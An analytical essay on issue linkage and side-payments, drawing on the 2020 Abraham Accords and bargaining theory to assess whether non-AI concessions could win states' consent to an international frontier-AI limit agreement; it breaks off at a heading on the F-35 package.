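# Issue linkage in the Abraham Accords and the prospects for a frontier-AI agreement

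## Issue linkage, the Abraham Accords and what an AI agreement would ask

Issue linkage means negotiating two or more issues as one settlement, so that a gain on one can offset a loss on another. In 2020 the United States used it to help bring four Arab states into open relations with Israel, under agreements now called the Abraham Accords. The concessions that persuaded those states mostly concerned other matters, such as a planned annexation, a territorial claim and a place on a terrorism list. Some AI researchers would like governments to accept limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A government that expects such limits to hurt it has little reason to accept them on their merits. Could concessions unrelated to AI persuade it to agree?

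### The Accords in outline

Normalization means opening official relations with Israel, from liaison offices up to full diplomatic ties. On September 15, 2020, Israel signed a peace treaty with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a shorter declaration of peace with Bahrain. Israel had met the UAE's condition by suspending its plan to annex parts of the West Bank. In November, the Trump administration notified Congress of a $23 billion arms sale to the UAE that included fifty F-35 stealth fighters. Bahrain got the least. The only benefit the former Israeli negotiator Joel Singer could find, in *Introductory Note to the Abraham Accords* (2021), was an American decision to designate one Bahraini group as terrorist. Sudan declared on October 23 that it would normalize relations, and the United States took it off the state sponsor of terrorism list, which restricts aid, arms sales and finance.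 Sudan signed the general Abraham Accords Declaration in January 2021 but never a bilateral agreement with Israel, according to the Middle East Institute's *The Abraham Accords* (2026). Morocco joined on December 22, 2020, by a declaration with Israel and the United States, twelve days after Washington recognized Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara, which the United Nations regards as disputed territory. Kazakhstan joined in November 2025, though it had had relations with Israel since the 1990s.

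The United States made most of the concessions, although Israel was the state that gained recognition. Singer calls this "expanding the pie": Washington adds something of its own when the two sides' concessions to each other are not enough for a deal that both want. It did so in 1975, when it promised Israel military and economic aid and a supply of oil on the same day that Israel agreed with Egypt to withdraw from part of the Sinai. In 2020 only one of the American concessions, recognition of Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara, appeared in a signed normalization agreement. The F-35s, the terrorist designation and Sudan's delisting were not in the texts.

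### Side-payments, and an invented example

Paul Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, gives the usual definition of linkage, the simultaneous discussion of two or more issues for joint settlement, and the two usual claims for it, that it makes agreement more likely and that it gives states a reason to stay in the agreement. He had already tested the first claim on old European alliance talks in *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012). Tollison and Willett (1979) had earlier set out the idea that both sides can gain from linkage, in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*. They observed that most of the well-publicized proposals for linkage at the time came from countries trying to carry their bargaining power from one field into another. Exchange and pressure are hard to separate in practice. For example, Sudan's reward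 in 2020 was the end of a penalty that the United States had imposed almost three decades earlier.

A side-payment is a concession, in money or in kind, added to a deal to win a party's consent. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, treat transfers and linkage as two separate ways of winning participation, but a concession in kind, such as an arms sale, combines the two to some extent. The main commitment and its side-payments form the bundle. Each state compares the bundle with its reservation value, what it expects to have without a deal and so the least it will accept.

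A proposed limit on frontier AI might be worth +10 to state A and −3 to state B, where no agreement is worth zero to either. B would refuse it. Now suppose A adds a concession on some other matter that costs A 2 and is worth 5 to B. A ends with 10 − 2 = 8 and B with −3 + 5 = 2, so both gain. They gain this much because the concession is worth more to B than it costs A. American recognition of Morocco's claim to Western Sahara was somewhat similar. Washington gave up no territory of its own, and Morocco had long awaited the decision, as the Century Foundation, an American think tank, noted in 2022.

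Suppose next that A's concession is an executive commitment, a promise made on a president's or government's own authority, which a successor can usually withdraw. B thinks there is a 50% chance that the concession will survive A's next change of government. If B would get all of the concession's value after that change, the concession is now worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to B. B's total is −0.5, and the deal fails, although neither the AI limit nor the concession has changed. B breaks even only when the chance of survival reaches 60%.

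Two changes could make the deal worthwhile for B. A has room to offer more, so it could make a concession worth 7 to B, which at even odds has an expected value of 3.5 and covers B's loss. This works only if such a concession exists and a successor would be no keener to cancel it. Alternatively, the two could agree that B may drop the limit if A withdraws the concession. B would then bear its loss of 3 only when it also keeps its gain of 5, so its expected result would be 0.5 × 2 = +1. This is a simple enforcement linkage, an arrangement in which breaking one commitment forfeits benefits under another. A's expected gain would fall to 4, which is still better than no agreement. But the calculation assumes that B can resume its AI program where it left off, at no cost, and a state that has closed laboratories and surrendered control of its chips probably cannot.

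The Accords' side-payments may not all have been this fragile. The United States recognized Moroccan sovereignty by presidential proclamation, whereas the Israel–UAE treaty, whose text is in the White House's *Abraham Accords Peace Agreement* (2020), required ratification, the formal approval, often by a legislature, that binds a state to an agreement. The 50% in the example is invented, and the real figure may have varied widely between bargains.

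### What the limit itself would involve

The −3 in the example stands for a list of duties. That list could be long for a frontier-AI agreement, meaning an accord between states to limit or jointly control the development of frontier AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the clearest picture of these duties in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft of fifteen articles with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organization that regards superintelligence, AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a likely cause of human extinction. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Other researchers have nonetheless used the draft as the reference agreement for a study of inspection, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI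 Research* (2026).

The first duty concerns training, the computation that produces an AI model. The draft measures it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips carry out. Parties would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025. They would report each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, with its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve it in writing. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train larger successors, and the draft caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP.

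*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a threshold for prohibition. The draft by Scher and colleagues is the strictest of these, at 10^24 FLOP. One other sets the threshold at 10^25 and two set it at 10^27, a thousand times higher than the Scher draft. With a higher threshold, a reluctant state would presumably give up less and need a smaller side-payment, but the agreement would also permit much more of what it is meant to prevent.

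Operations can be counted only if someone knows where the chips are, so within 120 days each party would gather every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. It would update the register every 90 days. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so an owner of undeclared chips could complete small training runs quickly but forbidden ones only very slowly. Officials would also track new chips from the factory onward, and a presumption of denial would apply to sales to states outside the agreement.

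Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared facilities, where they might use cameras, measure power consumption or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it matches. A party with credible information about a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the request needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This looks like a serious weakness, which the draft partly addresses by having both countries continue their own intelligence work alongside the common system.

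Two further obligations would add to the commitment. Parties would restrict research on better training methods, because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the ceiling would achieve what previously took 27 times as much computation. A state that wished to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

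### Why normalization was an easier thing to buy

The Accords contain very little like this. In the treaty published by the White House, Israel and the UAE agree to exchange ambassadors and to conclude agreements in fifteen fields, from civil aviation to water. The closest thing to a restraint is a promise to prevent terrorist or hostile activities against each other from their own territory. Neither side gives up a weapon or a technology, and there are no inspectors, because anyone can see whether an embassy has opened. All four Arab states had also already had informal dealings with Israel. Making these public hurt them politically, because the Arab League had committed itself in 2002 to withhold normalization until the Palestinians had a peace agreement. But they were mostly acknowledging existing relations, whereas an AI limit would require a state to stop doing something it valued.

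Violating an AI agreement would also be harder to detect and undo than breaking off diplomatic relations. Morocco, Tunisia and several other Arab states opened limited relations with Israel in the 1990s and suspended them in October 2000, after the second Palestinian uprising began. The suspensions were public and left Israel roughly where it had started. A state that trains a forbidden model has reason to do it in secret, and it still has the model after other states find out.

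Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this problem into a formal model. Two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to pause. The pause is sustainable only while each country's gain from it is at least as large as the cost of watching the other closely enough to make cheating unattractive. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so a cheat could reach the frozen frontier sooner with every month that passes, and the other country has less time to respond. In Gan's example cooperation remains sustainable for 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts 31.8 months; if it costs twice as much, it is not sustainable even at the start. These figures rest on assumed inputs and are no forecast. (The 2025 draft would slow the clock somewhat, since its council could cap the yearly production of AI chips.)

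The model suggests that if one country gains less from the pause than the other, and its smaller gain limits how much monitoring the two can accept, a side-payment to that country allows more monitoring. The payment alone does little to deter secret cheating, because a government that cheats undetected keeps the payment too.

### Whose consent matters

Some states will need much larger inducements than others to consent. The United States, currently the leading developer, would be giving up its lead. Scher and colleagues guess that if it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Gan estimates twelve, reasoning that a follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes. The United States is also the most likely source of side-payments. It could be generous in 2020 because other states took on the commitments it sought. Under an AI agreement, it would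 provide side-payments while also admitting foreign inspectors to its own companies' data centers.

Washington has already held talks on AI with China, its main rival. China has the opposite worry, that a pause would lock it into second place. A secret advance by China would also matter more than one by any other state. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, compared with 12 months for the weaker follower, and deterring the stronger follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A stronger rival would probably also need larger inducements to join an agreement.

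The third group consists of the few states that host large numbers of AI chips or supply what goes into them. These states have a great deal of leverage. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory market. Tracking new chips would be close to impossible without these states' cooperation, but cooperating would mean lost sales and restrictions on chip research. Several of them are already subject to export controls, which require a government license to sell or provide certain goods abroad. Taiwan presents a special difficulty because it could hardly sign a treaty on equal terms with Beijing. Scher and colleagues propose copying its position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to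 that treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

Most states have little AI capacity and would give up little by signing, at least for now. Their consent still matters, because developers could move to any country that stayed outside. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US–Chinese agreement without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. They propose offering these states benefits such as supervised access to AI chips, with sanctions in reserve. This part of an AI agreement would most resemble the Accords. Kazakhstan, the extreme case, could join the Accords easily because it already had the relations that membership required. A government with no large data centers could sign an AI agreement with similar ease. In return for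 the benefits, it would give up the option to build them later, which becomes more valuable as chips get cheaper and training methods improve.

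## When linked bargains succeed: theory, history and experiments

In the invented example, one state paid for the other's consent. Linkage theory began with a more even case, in which two treaties each help one government and hurt the other. Each government vetoes the treaty that hurts it, so both treaties fail, although signing them together might leave both governments better off. Tollison and Willett took this reasoning from the economics of exchange, in which people trade because they value the same goods differently.

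Cash would be more flexible than a second issue, since a government can pay any amount of it. But Conconi (2018) notes in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* that governments rarely buy concessions from each other with cash. They therefore have to find a second issue of about the right size.

Most agreements still deal with one issue at a time. *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen 2022) reviews attempts to explain this, beginning with Tollison and Willett's own warning that linkage becomes harder when many parties take part or when each party represents many interests. Horn and Mavroidis later argued that linkage multiplies the combinations of strategies negotiators must consider. If a trade agreement and an environmental agreement each allow four combinations, negotiators have eight to consider when the agreements are separate and sixteen when they are merged. A third agreement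 of the same kind would raise those totals to twelve and sixty-four. Only evidence from real negotiations could show whether their difficulty grows this way.

Uncertainty is another reason to keep agreements apart. Van Long and colleagues, whose model Vaaßen extends, assume that a country cannot leave only one part of a linked agreement. If one part turns out badly, for example because voters reject it, the country must either put up with it or give up the good part too. With two separate agreements, it could drop just the bad one. In this model, both governments prefer separate agreements from the start unless specific conditions hold.

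Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treats the list of issues as something negotiators choose. A zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Adding an issue can create or enlarge this zone, but it can also shrink or destroy it. For instance, two governments might be ready to sign a fishing agreement when one of them insists that the treaty also settle who owns an island. If no settlement of the island is acceptable to both, they lose the fishing agreement too, so they would do better to leave the island out. Sebenius also found that a powerful party can add or remove issues purely for its own benefit.

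The order of the talks also matters. Conconi describes a model by Copeland in which countries negotiate over trade and global pollution. Countries that export pollution-intensive goods want a binding commitment to free trade first, because free trade would lead them to pollute more and so strengthen their position in the pollution talks. The importing countries would rather negotiate both at once. In the terms used here, an irrevocable early concession can raise the recipient's reservation value, so the recipient demands more later for the main commitment.

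### Negotiation, enforcement and participation

The economist Giovanni Maggi divided linkage into three types in 2016, and Conconi organizes her survey around them. One of them, negotiation linkage, is the joint bargaining discussed so far. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which set up the World Trade Organization, for example, members had to accept most of the results as a whole, including rules on intellectual property that many trade negotiators would once have considered a separate subject.

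Enforcement linkage protected B in the invented example by letting it drop the AI limit if A withdrew its concession. The European Union similarly offers developing countries lower tariffs, which it can withdraw from a country that violates international conventions on forced labor. Participation linkage uses the threat of sanctions in one area to get countries to join an agreement in another.

A bargain can contain one type of linkage without the others. Two governments may trade concessions across issues without making either promise depend on the other being kept. Exchanging a suspended annexation for diplomatic relations is negotiation linkage whatever happens afterwards. It becomes enforcement linkage only if Israel would lose those relations by resuming the annexation.

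According to Vaaßen, Maggi found that none of the three types of linkage brings any gain if the issues are alike and do not affect each other. Differences between the issues can make each type worthwhile, but some parties may still end up worse off.

### How linked punishment deters cheating

Most international promises have no court that can enforce them. Theorists therefore usually look for agreements that governments keep out of self-interest, because they expect to deal with each other repeatedly. A government that cheats gains something now but loses later benefits when the other side stops cooperating. A government keeps the agreement if the later loss is at least as large as the immediate gain.

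Suppose that two countries have a trade agreement and would like an arms limit. These numbers are invented and apply to each country.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Loss from punishment | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade alone | 2 | 5 | Yes, with 3 to spare |
| Arms limit alone | 4 | 3 | No, 1 short |
| Trade and arms limit, linked | 6 | 8 | Yes, with 2 to spare |
| Two such arms limits, linked | 8 | 6 | No, 2 short |

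The arms limit fails by itself because a government that cheats gains 4 and loses only 3. Under a linked agreement, cheating on either issue ends cooperation on both, so a government that cheats on one might as well cheat on both. It would gain 2 + 4 = 6 but lose 5 + 3 = 8, so it does better to keep its word. Linkage works here because the loss from ending trade cooperation exceeds the gain from cheating on trade by 3, which more than covers the arms limit's shortfall of 1.

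Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, calls this excess "slack enforcing power" and defines it as the expected loss from punishment minus the expected gain from cheating. In the last row of the table, neither arms limit has any slack, so linking the two identical limits doubles the temptation to cheat, the punishment, and the shortfall between them. Conconi traces this result to Bernheim and Whinston, who studied companies that fix prices in several markets at once.

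The trade agreement must also have slack. If the two countries had already cut their tariffs as far as the threat of retaliation could support, they could support the arms limit only by accepting less ambitious trade terms. Limão found a similar result for trade and pollution, in a model that Conconi summarizes. When the two policies are independent of each other, linkage strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other.

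The effect of linkage also depends on how the issues interact. Two issues are substitutes if a gain on one matters less to a government that already has a gain on the other. Cheating on both then brings less than the sum of the two gains, and losing both kinds of cooperation hurts more than the sum of the two losses, so linkage strengthens deterrence. Linking complements has the opposite effect, because cheating on one makes cheating on the other more profitable. AI limits and arms control might well be complements, since a government with a secretly trained AI system could perhaps gain more from violating an arms control agreement.

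In Spagnolo's model, linking complements does no harm by itself. A government could break two separate agreements on the same day, so they must deter that even without linkage. Linkage can do harm if it stops governments from delegating each issue to an independent agency, such as a central bank, when the agencies would not have coordinated their cheating. In that case, separate agreements may hold better than a linked one, provided neither issue has much more slack than the other. But Spagnolo leaves out the administrative costs of linkage, and punishment in the model starts when the other government observes a breach, so the result is of little use against secret AI training.

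*Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) extends the idea to third parties and to domestic politics. Breaching an international agreement can bring down a domestic bargain, and vice versa, so a government with credibility to spare at home can use it to support a promise abroad. Lohmann also derives conditions under which governments do better to keep the two levels separate. The table suggests how linkage can backfire. If cheating on the arms limit gained a government 7 instead of 4, cheating on both issues would gain it 9 and lose it 8. The linked agreement would then fail, including the trade agreement, which was safe on its own.

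### Benefits that outsiders do not get

Agreements among many countries often run into trouble before anyone has a chance to cheat. If an agreement reduces a danger for everybody, a country can stay out and still benefit, which economists call free-riding. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying, while a club good is one that members can keep to themselves.

Environmental agreements suffer badly from free-riding. In the 1990s, Barrett proposed tying them to trade, so that a country that stayed out would face sanctions. Others suggested tying them to shared research, which members can partly withhold from outsiders through patents. A country deciding whether to join then weighs what it saves by free-riding against the trade or technology it would miss.

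Carraro and Marchiori ask whether countries would agree to such a link. In their model, identical countries first vote on whether to link an environmental agreement with a research agreement, which requires unanimity. They then decide what to sign, and finally set their policies. The linked agreement attracts at least as many members as the environmental agreement would alone, but no more than the research agreement would alone. The drawback is that some countries that would have joined a separate research agreement now stay out of both.

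For example, suppose that of ten countries, three would sign the environmental agreement, all ten would sign the research agreement, and seven would sign the two linked together. In the most common case, the countries vote for linkage if

E(7) − F(3) > R(10) − R(7).

Here E(7) is what a member gets from an environmental agreement of seven countries, F(3) is what a free-rider gets when only three cooperate, and R is what a member gets from research cooperation among ten or seven countries. The left side is a former free-rider's gain from joining the larger environmental agreement, and the right side is what a research partner loses when three others leave. If a country gains more by free-riding on three others than by belonging to an agreement of seven, the left side is negative, and linkage will usually fail the vote. The model has no leading country that could impose the link on the rest.

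Tying issues together can also drive away important countries. In a model by Conconi and Perroni, which Conconi includes in her survey, a rule that countries must cooperate on both trade and the environment or on neither tends to help when the environmental stakes are small relative to the trade stakes. When compliance is expensive and outsiders gain little from a partial agreement, the same rule can lead a single country to prefer staying out of both. An AI limit would be expensive for the leading developers, but they would probably also gain a good deal from others' restraint, so the model gives reasons both for and against tying.

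The best-known success of this method is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which bans members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals called CFCs with non-members. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, attribute the treaty's success to a tipping point. Once enough countries had joined, each remaining country did better inside the trading group than outside. The treaty entered into force only after a minimum number of countries had joined, so the early members took little risk.

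Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that this is easy to repeat, because outsiders can retaliate with tariffs of their own. Each country then wants to join only if it expects more than half of the others to join. They tested the idea on 600 students at two German universities, who played in groups of five for money. Without linkage, a player always earned 3 tokens more by refusing to contribute to the common good. With linkage, contributing was the best choice if enough others did it. When all four partners contributed and the gains from trade were small, a player earned 14 tokens by joining them and 13 by refusing. When the gains were large, a player earned 22 by joining and 13 by refusing. A player who contributed alone earned 2 in either version.

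Success depended heavily on how the groups decided on linkage. In some groups, a single player could impose it. With large gains from trade, 19 of 20 such groups tried linkage and 15 of these coordinated successfully. With small gains, all 20 groups tried it and fewer than half succeeded. Other groups needed a large enough majority for linkage, and the players who voted for it then had to contribute. These groups were slower to try it, but nearly all that did so succeeded. Even with small gains, three-quarters of them adopted linkage and made it work. Players saw after each round what the others had done, which governments cannot count on, and five students are easier to coordinate than dozens of states. Still, the results give a reason to negotiate a link with the main parties before using it to press the others.

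### What alliance negotiations show

Historical evidence on linkage is thin because failed negotiations leave fewer records than treaties do. A researcher who studies only signed agreements can count how many contain side-payments but cannot tell whether the side-payments helped, because such offers may have been just as common in talks that failed. To address this, Poast collected data on European alliance talks that ended without agreement, added them to an existing database of alliance treaties, and looked at whether the parties had offered each other trade concessions.

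Simply comparing the two groups could still mislead, because governments may have offered trade mainly in talks that were already going well. The offers would then seem to cause agreements that would have happened anyway. Poast therefore used matching, which compares each negotiation that included a trade offer with similar negotiations that did not. He also developed a way to treat talks among several states as one event, whereas researchers commonly split them into pairs of states.

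In his doctoral dissertation, Poast found that an economic offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945, enough to turn a 40% chance into a 76% chance. This large estimate comes from matching, which can correct only for differences that the researcher has recorded, and the warmth of a diplomatic relationship is hard to record. Old sources may also omit some of the trade offers made in failed talks, which would make the offers look more effective than they were.

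In his 2013 article on the same question, however, Poast reports that trade offers had no positive effect on alliance talks between 1815 and 1859. One plausible reason is that trade concessions were worth less to governments before European trade opened up in the 1860s. If so, a side-payment works only when the recipient badly wants it, and the average effect in one period is a poor guide to the effect in another.

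Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, tested whether linkage helps agreements hold by studying buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or have recently fought. They are a hard test because they are so exposed to invasion that allies hesitate to stand by them. Buffer states whose alliances contained trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies than other allied buffer states did. They also avoided invasion and occupation more often, and third parties attacked them less. Poast concludes that if linkage works here, it should work almost anywhere. That may go too far, because an ally that grants trade privileges may already care more about the buffer state, and would then have defended it anyway.

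These findings are encouraging for side-payments in general, because governments have apparently let trade influence decisions about war and peace, where mistakes could end their independence. But the parties to an alliance usually share an enemy, and each gains if its partner grows richer and stronger. Between rivals, the same trade concession strengthens a possible opponent, which is a further disadvantage for the government offering it. An alliance also adds to each member's security, whereas an AI limit would require a state to give up something it may regard as essential to its security. The 36 points therefore cannot serve as an estimate for the United States and China, and probably overstate what a similar offer would achieve between them.

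Payments could help rivals by signalling intentions, a benefit that allies need less. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Can money buy peace?*, model two players who may fight because neither knows what the other intends. A side-payment rewards the peaceful choice and serves as a credible signal that helps the players overcome this uncertainty. The model assumes that payments have no transaction costs, but real concessions between states, such as a change in export controls or a decision on disputed territory, are harder to transfer.

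### Binding and non-binding offers in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can separate the value of an offer from its reliability, which historical records seldom allow. *Make Him an Offer He Can't Refuse*, later published as *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict*, did this with a two-stage game. One player could offer the other a payment to settle, and pairs that did not settle went on to a costly conflict. For some pairs the offers were binding, so accepting the payment ended the dispute, while non-binding offers left conflict possible even after the payment was accepted.

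Game theory predicts that in the version with binding offers, the proposer will offer just enough to make a settlement worthwhile and keep most of the gain, and the other player will accept. In the non-binding version, it predicts that proposers will offer nothing and every pair will fight, because nobody will pay for a promise that the other side has no reason to keep.

Binding offers reduced conflict, but responders refused 30% of them, even though proposers offered more equal terms than the theory predicted. The theory assumes that a player accepts any offer better than fighting. Some players evidently wanted more, perhaps because they thought the division unfair. Governments answer to publics that may react in the same way, so a bundle that leaves a state only slightly better off than it would be without a deal could fail.

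Non-binding offers worked better than predicted, although not as well as binding ones. With binding offers, 87% of the savings came from avoided conflicts. With non-binding offers, only 39% did, and the other 61% came from players spending less on the conflicts they still had. A payment without a guarantee thus seems to have made players less aggressive even when it did not prevent conflict. This is only slightly reassuring for an AI agreement, because a somewhat less intense race might still produce the system the agreement was meant to prevent.

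### What makes a side-payment credible between states

No experimenter enforces settlements between governments, and even a ratified treaty depends on later governments carrying it out. One practical response is to time payments carefully. *Transfers in climate action teams* (Kerr, Lippert and Lou, 2025) considers countries that gain a lot from climate cooperation and pay others that gain little. If the payers cannot commit in advance, cooperation is possible in the widest range of cases when they pay after the recipients have committed to investments in clean technology but before anyone knows the resulting emissions. Waiting until emissions are known keeps the payments smaller, but cooperation then works in fewer cases. An AI agreement would face a comparable choice between paying when a state registers its chips and paying after inspectors have confirmed its restraint.

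*Side Payments in World Politics* (Kapstein, May 2025) starts from the same difficulty. A side payment works only if it is credible, and theories usually ensure this by assuming a binding agreement, but no authority stands above states to enforce one. Kapstein compared the theories, mostly from game theory and environmental economics, with what happens when governments make such deals. In climate finance, for example, industrial countries have paid developing countries billions less than they promised, according to a summary of the article by Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, where he teaches. Governments that have seen this happen will place less trust in later promises.

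Kapstein's main finding is that both sides are more likely to keep to a side-payment when it is inexpensive and does them little political harm. The parties must also want different things from the negotiation, and payments may fail if a country can free-ride on the agreement or if either government lacks credibility. He recommends thinking of a side-payment as a flow, because a state may need continuing inducements to stay in an agreement. Since the payer has to keep paying, the payments are more likely to be small than large.

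The recipient may still gain a lot, since recognizing a territorial claim or removing a country from a sanctions list may matter far less to the giver than to the recipient. But many such concessions are single decisions, so after making one the giver has nothing further to withhold. It would have to threaten to reverse the decision, and if it could do so easily, the recipient would have reason to doubt the concession from the start.

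## The United Arab Emirates: suspended annexation and the promise of F-35s

The UAE was the first Arab state to agree to normalization in 2020, and it got the largest promises in return: suspended annexation and F-35 fighters. Six years later, Israel had still not declared annexation, but there was no sign that any of the F-35s, the better documented promise, had arrived.

### The Emirati offer

Israel has occupied the West Bank since 1967, and the Palestinians want it for a state of their own. In January 2020 President Trump presented a peace plan, the Vision for Peace, that would let Israel declare parts of the West Bank its own territory. Israeli politicians call this applying sovereignty, and most other governments call it annexation. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu planned to move ahead from July 1.

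Emirati interest in normalization predated the plan. *Kushner* (Kahana, 2022) summarizes a memoir by Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and adviser. Kushner wrote that the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, visited him secretly in May 2019 with a message from Mohammed bin Zayed, the UAE's de facto ruler. The message was that the UAE was ready for full normalization and wanted to be the first to do so, although Otaiba warned that the step was dangerous and could expose his country to harsh criticism.

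The annexation plan gave the UAE something to ask for in return for normalization. In June 2020 Otaiba wrote in an Israeli newspaper, in Hebrew, that Israel had to choose between the two. According to Axios' *Behind the scenes* (2020), at the end of that month he took the White House an offer to normalize relations if Israel announced that annexation was off the table. In Kushner's account, however, the Emiratis first wanted only partial normalization, and Otaiba offered full normalization on July 2, after Kushner's colleague Avi Berkowitz told them that partial normalization was not enough.

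Netanyahu then increased his own demands, insisting on normalization with three Arab states. Ten days of round-the-clock talks produced more than 100 drafts. Kushner wrote that one of the hardest arguments was over how to describe what Israel would refrain from doing. Trump, Netanyahu and Mohammed bin Zayed announced the deal after a telephone call on August 13.

### What Israel promised, and for how long

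In the White House's *Joint Statement* of that day, Israel agreed to "suspend declaring sovereignty" over the areas in Trump's plan, at Trump's request and with Emirati support. The statement set no end date for the suspension. It covered only the declaration of sovereignty, so Israel could keep building settlements. That same week, Israeli crews began work on a settlement expansion and a new road for settlers, according to Palestinian media reports collected in the Foundation for Middle East Peace's *Settlement & Annexation Report* (2020).

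The treaty that Israel and the UAE signed on September 15 does not mention annexation. In the text that the White House published, the preamble reaffirms the joint statement and commits both countries to work for a negotiated solution between Israelis and Palestinians. A lawyer could argue that annexation would go against the preamble, but no article makes Emirati recognition depend on the suspension, so the treaty contains no enforcement linkage. Article 9 requires each country to meet its obligations "without regard to action or inaction of any other party". The phrase probably refers to outsiders, but it gives little support to a government that wants to tie the treaty to something else.

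Within hours, Israeli and Emirati leaders disagreed about how long the suspension would last. Netanyahu said on television that his plans had not changed. Mohammed bin Zayed wrote on Twitter that the three leaders had agreed "to stop further Israeli annexation". DW's *Israel and UAE to start diplomatic ties* quotes both statements. His minister of state for foreign affairs, Anwar Gargash, called the result a "decisive freeze" in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Freeze on annexation of Palestinian territories a significant diplomatic achievement* (2020). Gargash told reporters that the UAE saw what others called a suspension as a stop to annexation.

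The Americans sided with Netanyahu on the wording. David Friedman, the US ambassador to Israel, said the negotiators had chosen "suspended" carefully because it meant a temporary halt. Trump said only that annexation was off the table "right now". Four days later, Kushner said Israel had agreed not to proceed without American consent, which Washington did not plan to give for some time (The Algemeiner, *US Won’t Approve Israeli Annexations for ‘Some Time,’ Kushner Says*, 2020).

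There may also have been a private time limit. Bloomberg's *U.S. Won't Back Israeli Annexation Before 2024* relays a Times of Israel report, based on unnamed sources, that the Trump administration had promised the UAE not to recognize an annexation before January 2024. Otaiba seemed to confirm a time limit in September 2023, when he said that the deal had rested on "a certain time period" that was almost over, and that the UAE had no leverage over decisions made after it (JNS, *UAE envoy*). This is hard to reconcile with what Gargash had told the public in 2020.

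The vagueness about how long Israel would suspend annexation probably helped both governments. The leader of the main settlers' council accused Netanyahu of deceiving his voters even though the suspension was temporary, and the UAE could hardly have presented a pause of about three years as a victory for the Palestinians. But the vagueness also left the two governments with no agreed way to tell when the promise would end. An AI limit would need a much clearer end date, because each side would otherwise have to guess when the other might resume training.

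### Paying by not acting

Most side-payments transfer something to the recipient. Israel instead suspended an annexation it had not yet carried out, so it gave up no money, territory or weapons. Accepting this kind of side-payment can reward a government for making a threat.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that open relations with Israel would give the UAE 3 points of benefit in trade and security and 4 points of harm from other Arabs' criticism. The UAE would refuse, because the total of −1 is worse than its reservation value, the 0 it gets without a deal. Israel then announces an annexation that would harm the UAE by 2 points. The reservation value falls to −2, while a deal that prevents the annexation still gives the UAE −1. The UAE accepts, although it ends up worse off than before the announcement.

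Kushner's story about May 2019 suggests that the UAE already expected to gain from normalization, so this calculation may exaggerate the effect of the annexation threat. The threat may have influenced the timing and public explanation of the UAE's decision more than the decision itself. It is also unclear whether Netanyahu intended the plan as a bargaining chip. In August 2020, Tareq Baconi, an analyst at the Palestinian think tank Al-Shabaka, suggested that Netanyahu either had never meant to annex anything and was now collecting a reward for holding back, or had tried, failed and needed a distraction.

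The suspension of annexation also differed from the usual example of linkage because it was closely related to normalization. Normalization was politically difficult for an Arab government mainly because of the Palestinians, and a concession about Palestinian land directly reduced that difficulty. Gargash could argue that recognizing Israel had kept a two-state solution possible, an argument that a deal for fighter jets alone would not have supported. States reluctant to join an AI agreement might similarly value a rival's restraint on AI more than an unrelated favor, since it would reduce the danger that made them reluctant. The Palestinians had no part in the bargain, however, and the Palestinian Authority said the UAE was not entitled to speak on their behalf.

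Israel can end its suspension of annexation at any time, which is a weakness but also helps sustain the bargain. The suspension continues from day to day, as Kapstein recommends, and so does the exchange of ambassadors, so each government has something to take back. The UAE can also impose milder penalties. It called off a visit by Netanyahu before the Israeli election of March 2021, when it looked as if he was using the trip in his campaign, according to Jacobs in *Abraham Accords Bring Stronger Trilateral Ties for Israel, UAE, and Morocco*. But an Israeli government would find it very difficult to reverse an annexation, whereas an ambassador can return after a crisis. If the UAE ever had to carry out its threat, it would probably be too late to protect the land.

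### The F-35 package

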